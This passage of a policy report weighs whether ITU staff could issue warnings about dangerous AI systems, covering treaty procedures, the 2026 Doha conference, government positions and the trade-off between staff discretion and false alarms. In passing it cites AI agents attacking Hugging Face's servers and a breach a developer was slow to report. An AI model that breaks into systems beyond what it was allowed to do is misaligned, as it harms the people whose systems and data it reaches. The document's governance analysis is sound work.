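The Flame warning of 2012 shows that officials can issue a warning without prior permission and face no consequences. A Secretary-General who wanted permission could ask the Council to authorize her to issue AI warnings. However, the ITU Constitution limits the Council to powers that the Plenipotentiary Conference has delegated to it. A government could argue that judging the safety of a company's product is a new policy, which the Council can't adopt by itself. A resolution of the Plenipotentiary Conference would be much harder to challenge, because the Conference determines the ITU's general policy.

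Even that resolution might not cover every dangerous AI system. A conference can't override the Constitution by resolution, and the purposes in Article 1 all concern telecommunication in some way. Governments that wanted warnings about a chatbot's dangerous advice, for example, would probably have to amend the Constitution.

An ITU resolution would not make a developer hand over its records, because that takes national law. Governments could revise the International Telecommunication Regulations to promise one another that they would pass such laws or report serious AI incidents.

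| Instrument | Votes needed | Earliest date after Doha | What staff could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff practice | None | December 2026 | Relay governments' warnings |
| Council resolution | A majority; 25 of 48 is always enough | Spring 2027, or sooner at an extra session | Relay reports from companies and institutes |
| Provisional solution under No. 79 | A majority of Member States, or 98 on a strict count | About late June 2027 | The same, if governments dispute the Council's power |
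| Plenipotentiary resolution | More for than against | Late 2030, or early 2028 at an extraordinary conference | Issue warnings about attacks on networks |
| Revised Regulations | The usual conference majority, then each government's consent | No conference known to be planned | Receive reports that governments have a duty to send |
| Amendment to the Constitution | Two-thirds of accredited delegations with the right to vote | The same as for a Plenipotentiary resolution, but in force later | Issue warnings about any AI system |

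The 2028 date is optimistic. It assumes that 130 governments ask for an extraordinary conference almost at once and that the host then gives the usual year's notice.

### Amending the Constitution

Article 55 of the Constitution sets out how governments can amend it. A Member State must get its proposal to the Secretary-General at least eight months before the Plenipotentiary Conference opens, and she must publish it at least six months before. Delegations may propose changes at any time, including during the conference, but only to amendments submitted by the eight-month deadline.

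The Doha conference opened on 9 November 2026, so proposals for treaty amendments were due by 9 March. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, four months after that deadline, so it was too late for governments to respond with a new amendment. The next ordinary chance is the 2030 conference. If that also opens in November, proposals will be due around March 2030.

More than half of the accredited delegations must be present to debate an amendment. To pass, it needs the approval of two-thirds of all accredited delegations with the right to vote, not just two-thirds of those voting. Delegations from 179 governments went to Doha, and 173 votes were cast in the election for Secretary-General. With those numbers, an amendment would have needed between 116 and 120 votes, and about 60 delegations could have blocked it, even by abstaining or staying out of the room.

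Governments must then ratify the amendment, which often means getting their parliaments to agree. The conference chooses the date it takes effect, and it applies between the governments that have ratified it by then. A government can't ratify only some of the amendments from a conference. That might help supporters of alerts, because a government that wanted the other changes would have to accept alerts as well. But if the alert power were unpopular enough, governments could decline to ratify any of the amendments, so delegations that wanted other amendments would have a reason to keep it out.

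Governments that hadn't ratified an amendment on alerts could also say that the Secretary-General was speaking without their authority, since she can hardly warn the world on behalf of only some members. The same problem could arise with an amendment to the Convention, which lists her functions in detail and has a separate amendment procedure in its Article 42.

### Revising the Regulations

The International Telecommunication Regulations bind governments, so they would be a natural place for a duty to report AI incidents. A world conference would have to revise them, and under Article 54 of the ITU Constitution, the revision would apply only to governments that agreed to it. A government that signed without objecting would apply it provisionally, and after 36 months without a response, the ITU would treat that government as having agreed.

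A revision could bind only some countries, as happened with the last one in 2012, and only those countries would have to report incidents. The duty to report would achieve little if the countries where the largest AI developers work stayed out.

Governments also disagree about whether to hold another conference. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* described a dispute before Doha in which some proposals would have reopened negotiations on the Regulations and others would have ended the ITU's review of them. The ITU didn't explain in its closing announcement how governments had settled the dispute.

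### What the Doha conference decided

The conference ended on 27 November 2026, and 158 of the 179 governments that attended signed its Final Acts, the official record of what it adopted. The ITU posted a provisional version the same day, but CircleID reported that only authorised users could read it. The public therefore has only summaries of the decisions on AI and emergencies, not the full text.

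Delegates agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and help developing countries build skills, IT-Online reported. They also agreed to support disaster systems for all hazards and to identify urgent communications needs in humanitarian crises. The summaries of these agreements do not mention AI incidents, warnings about AI systems or any new authority for staff.

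Syria's state news agency, SANA, described a more ambitious result. Its article *بمشاركة سوريا.. الاتحاد الدولي للاتصالات يقر خططه الاستراتيجية والمالية حتى 2030* (2026) reported that the conference had adopted decisions to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance and cybersecurity and to protect critical digital infrastructure. An alert system could fit under any of these. But SANA also reported that delegations from 194 countries took part, which is the ITU's entire membership and 15 more than attended, so its account may be inaccurate elsewhere too. The Final Acts may still contain a clause on incidents that no summary mentions, but the ITU would probably have included a new role in AI emergencies in its own announcement.

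Resolution 214, on AI technologies and telecommunication, was the ITU's main Plenipotentiary resolution on AI before Doha. Governments adopted it in Bucharest in 2022, and the Secretary-General reported to the Council in March 2026 on the work done under it. ITU says it had more than 470 AI standards and related publications finished or in progress. It also ran training courses and competitions and, as part of its work on natural hazard warnings, used AI to map places where people can't receive a warning on their phones. The Secretary-General reported no work on AI incidents and asked for no authority to issue alerts.

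The Doha priorities closely resemble that list, so governments seem to have continued the work of Resolution 214 without changing its direction. Lack of time doesn't fully explain why they didn't go further, because the deadline for ordinary proposals was 19 October 2026, according to ITU, three months after the attack on Hugging Face. No government is known to have proposed a resolution on AI incidents by then.

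SANA also reported that the conference approved the ITU's strategic and financial plans through 2030. Staff can still do work the plans don't mention, but a Secretary-General who wanted an alert desk would have to fund it within limits that governments had just set for other purposes.

### Where governments stand on a wider AI role

The European Union stated its position most clearly. On 8 June 2026, ministers agreed 16 points for the ITU's Doha conference, set out in the Council of the EU's *EU-holdninger, der skal indtages med henblik på ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026). They supported the ITU's role in AI "within its mandate", working with other UN agencies on trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and gave the AI for Good summits as an example. They wanted the ITU to avoid overlapping with other organisations. They opposed a conference to revise the Telecommunication Regulations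 and wanted no increase in the basic unit used to calculate each government's contribution.

An alert desk would conflict with several of these points, especially the one about money. But the EU also wanted the ITU to have more capacity to help governments prevent, detect and stop interference with satellite navigation, because such interference endangers ships and aircraft. Supporters of a desk could use this request, since it shows that EU governments will back a larger role for ITU staff when the danger is serious and the subject is clearly the ITU's business. The governments agreed on this position about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and some might now see AI agents differently.

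The United States' position on AI is harder to establish from its own papers. Its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) carries the label "UNOC to CV/CS", which appears to mean no change to the Convention or the Constitution. By 25 October it had 14 addenda. Thirteen had descriptive titles, which covered subjects such as satellite filings and several existing resolutions, but none named Resolution 214. Nothing in the titles suggests that the United States wanted the ITU to handle AI emergencies, though it may have set out its views on AI in the untitled addendum or in a joint regional proposal.

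In the African Telecommunication Union's *Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2026), 21 African governments also endorsed leaving both treaties unchanged. Like the American paper, it is dated 9 March, the deadline for amendments. If those 21 governments, the United States and all 27 EU members voted against an amendment on alerts, they would need only about ten more delegations to block it.

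African governments may still be open to a wider AI role. At a preparatory meeting in Nairobi in April 2025, they asked for stronger cybersecurity, better communications during disasters and "inclusive AI and data-governance ecosystems", according to ITU's *WTDC 25 Provisional Final Report* (2025). Countries with small security agencies would gain the most from a relay. They might support one that required no treaty change and came with help for the offices receiving the warnings.

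The Gulf states have no known joint position on AI alerts. They belong to the League of Arab States, which in April 2025 proposed describing AI as a "strategic enabler" of public administration (summary of *Arab Common Proposal for the Draft Revision of the Baku Declaration 2025*, 2025), but that concerns AI's benefits rather than its dangers. The Gulf states' conduct in 2026, when Iran attacked their networks, may be better evidence. They wanted ITU staff to monitor and assess the damage, and got a Council resolution for it, but they wanted governments to decide what staff should look at.

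China's government has published no known paper on the question, but a Chinese representative led work with colleagues from India, Malaysia and Iran on APT's *New Res (AI)*, a proposed resolution for the standardization sector on the safety and trustworthiness of AI in telecommunications. China therefore seems comfortable with an ITU role in AI safety when it takes the form of voluntary standards that governments control.

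The Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), which includes Russia, came closest to raising the dangers of AI at Doha. On 15 July 2026 its members discussed a possible proposal on the "opportunities and risks" of AI, according to RCC's *58th Meeting of the Working Group on Cooperation with the ITU* (2026). They can't have been responding to the attack, which Hugging Face disclosed the next day. They also discussed terms of service for elected ITU officials, but there is no sign that this concerned the officials' power to issue warnings.

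The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, belongs to two of the ITU's Sectors but has no vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (August 2026) supported ITU studies of AI that stay within the agency's technical remit and don't duplicate work elsewhere. It opposed making cybersecurity a priority in the ITU's strategic plan or giving the agency a larger role in UN discussions of cybersecurity. The society mainly fears that governments will use the ITU to take control of the internet from the engineers, companies and civil society groups that now help run it. A desk that only passed on messages would barely threaten that arrangement, but the society might worry about what governments would add to the desk later.

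These papers show support for AI standards, training and assistance, and much less for new powers. Nobody is known to have proposed an alert relay, so the papers don't show that anyone rejected one.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China chose to keep urgent messages about AI between themselves. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In early October, the US Treasury Secretary was still proposing a notification process, so the channel probably wasn't working yet.

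A direct channel suits both the United States and China. Each government can decide what to tell the other, and no ITU official can publish the message or pass it to a third country. The two governments also control most of the information that would be useful to an ITU desk, since many of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. If their own channel works, they will have little reason to pay for another one.

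The other 192 ITU members can't rely on a channel between Washington and Beijing, though. Two rivals may want a private line so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack, but a hospital in Malta needs to be told to check its servers. The channel could still help the ITU indirectly. If Washington and Beijing agree on what counts as an AI incident, other governments could borrow their definition and save months of drafting.

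### The case for and against staff discretion

Supporters of letting staff issue warnings on their own judgement argue first that if every warning needs governments' approval, none will arrive during an attack as short as July's.

Opponents can accept that and still prefer a relay approved in advance, which could be just as fast. But a relay works only if somebody who knows about the danger is willing to report it. In the Medicare case, a senior official at Services Australia did not want to publish anything without OpenAI's agreement. A developer's home government might be equally reluctant, especially if it used the same system in its own ministries. Staff discretion is therefore most valuable when those who know about a danger choose not to report it.

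The two incidents of 2026 don't show how common that is. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days. Australia kept quiet about a breach at first, but the breach was old and Australia rated its impact as low.

False alarms are the most serious objection. Suppose staff receive 100 reports in a year, of which five describe real and serious dangers. If they recognise four of those five and wrongly believe one in ten of the others, they would issue about 13 or 14 warnings, nine or ten of them false. Companies would lose customers needlessly, hospitals might disconnect systems they needed, and people would soon stop reading the warnings.

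A supporter could answer that staff should ask a second expert. If the second expert is as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently, false alarms would fall to about one a year, against three correct warnings. But the ITU would miss nearly two of the five real dangers, and every warning would take longer. Staff could also limit the harm from a wrong warning by asking people only to check their records for certain internet addresses. That would suit an attack on servers better than a danger that people can avoid only by switching a system off.

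Opponents also worry about political capture, where a government or company might gain influence over which warnings staff issue. The Secretary-General's nationality and her outside experts' business ties would already invite suspicion. She could be fair and still look biased if most of her warnings concerned Chinese systems.

Requiring governments' approval would still leave the decision political, however, because it would give the most influence to the government with the most to hide, as ICAO's rules did for countries at war. The opponents' best reply is that a government's veto can at least be visible, whereas nobody outside the ITU would know about a warning that staff decided not to send. Staff could address much of this objection by publishing a list of the reports they received and what they did with each, perhaps six months later, though some companies would refuse to report on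 those terms.

A developer that discovers its AI agent has broken into somebody's server can currently choose when to tell people. If a confidential report to the ITU might become a public warning the next morning, the developer's lawyers would advise against sending one. Governments might hold back for the same reason. The ITU also depends on their goodwill for its work on radio frequencies and satellites, and a quarrel with the United States or China over AI could easily spread to that work.

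Supporters can point out that there is little voluntary cooperation to lose. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after learning of the Medicare breach to tell Australia, even without the threat of an ITU warning. WHO also gained powers after SARS despite having offended Canada. But WHO had its own doctors and an undisputed responsibility for disease. The ITU would be asking for trust in a field where it has never investigated an incident and where its members disagree about whether it should have a role.

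A relay could provide some of the missing evidence. If staff ran one for two years and recorded every request by a company or government not to forward a report, governments would know before the 2030 conference how often a serious danger had stayed hidden. Supporters could ask for the Secretary-General to have discretion in only those cases if there had been several, but they would have little reason to ask for more than the relay if there had been none.
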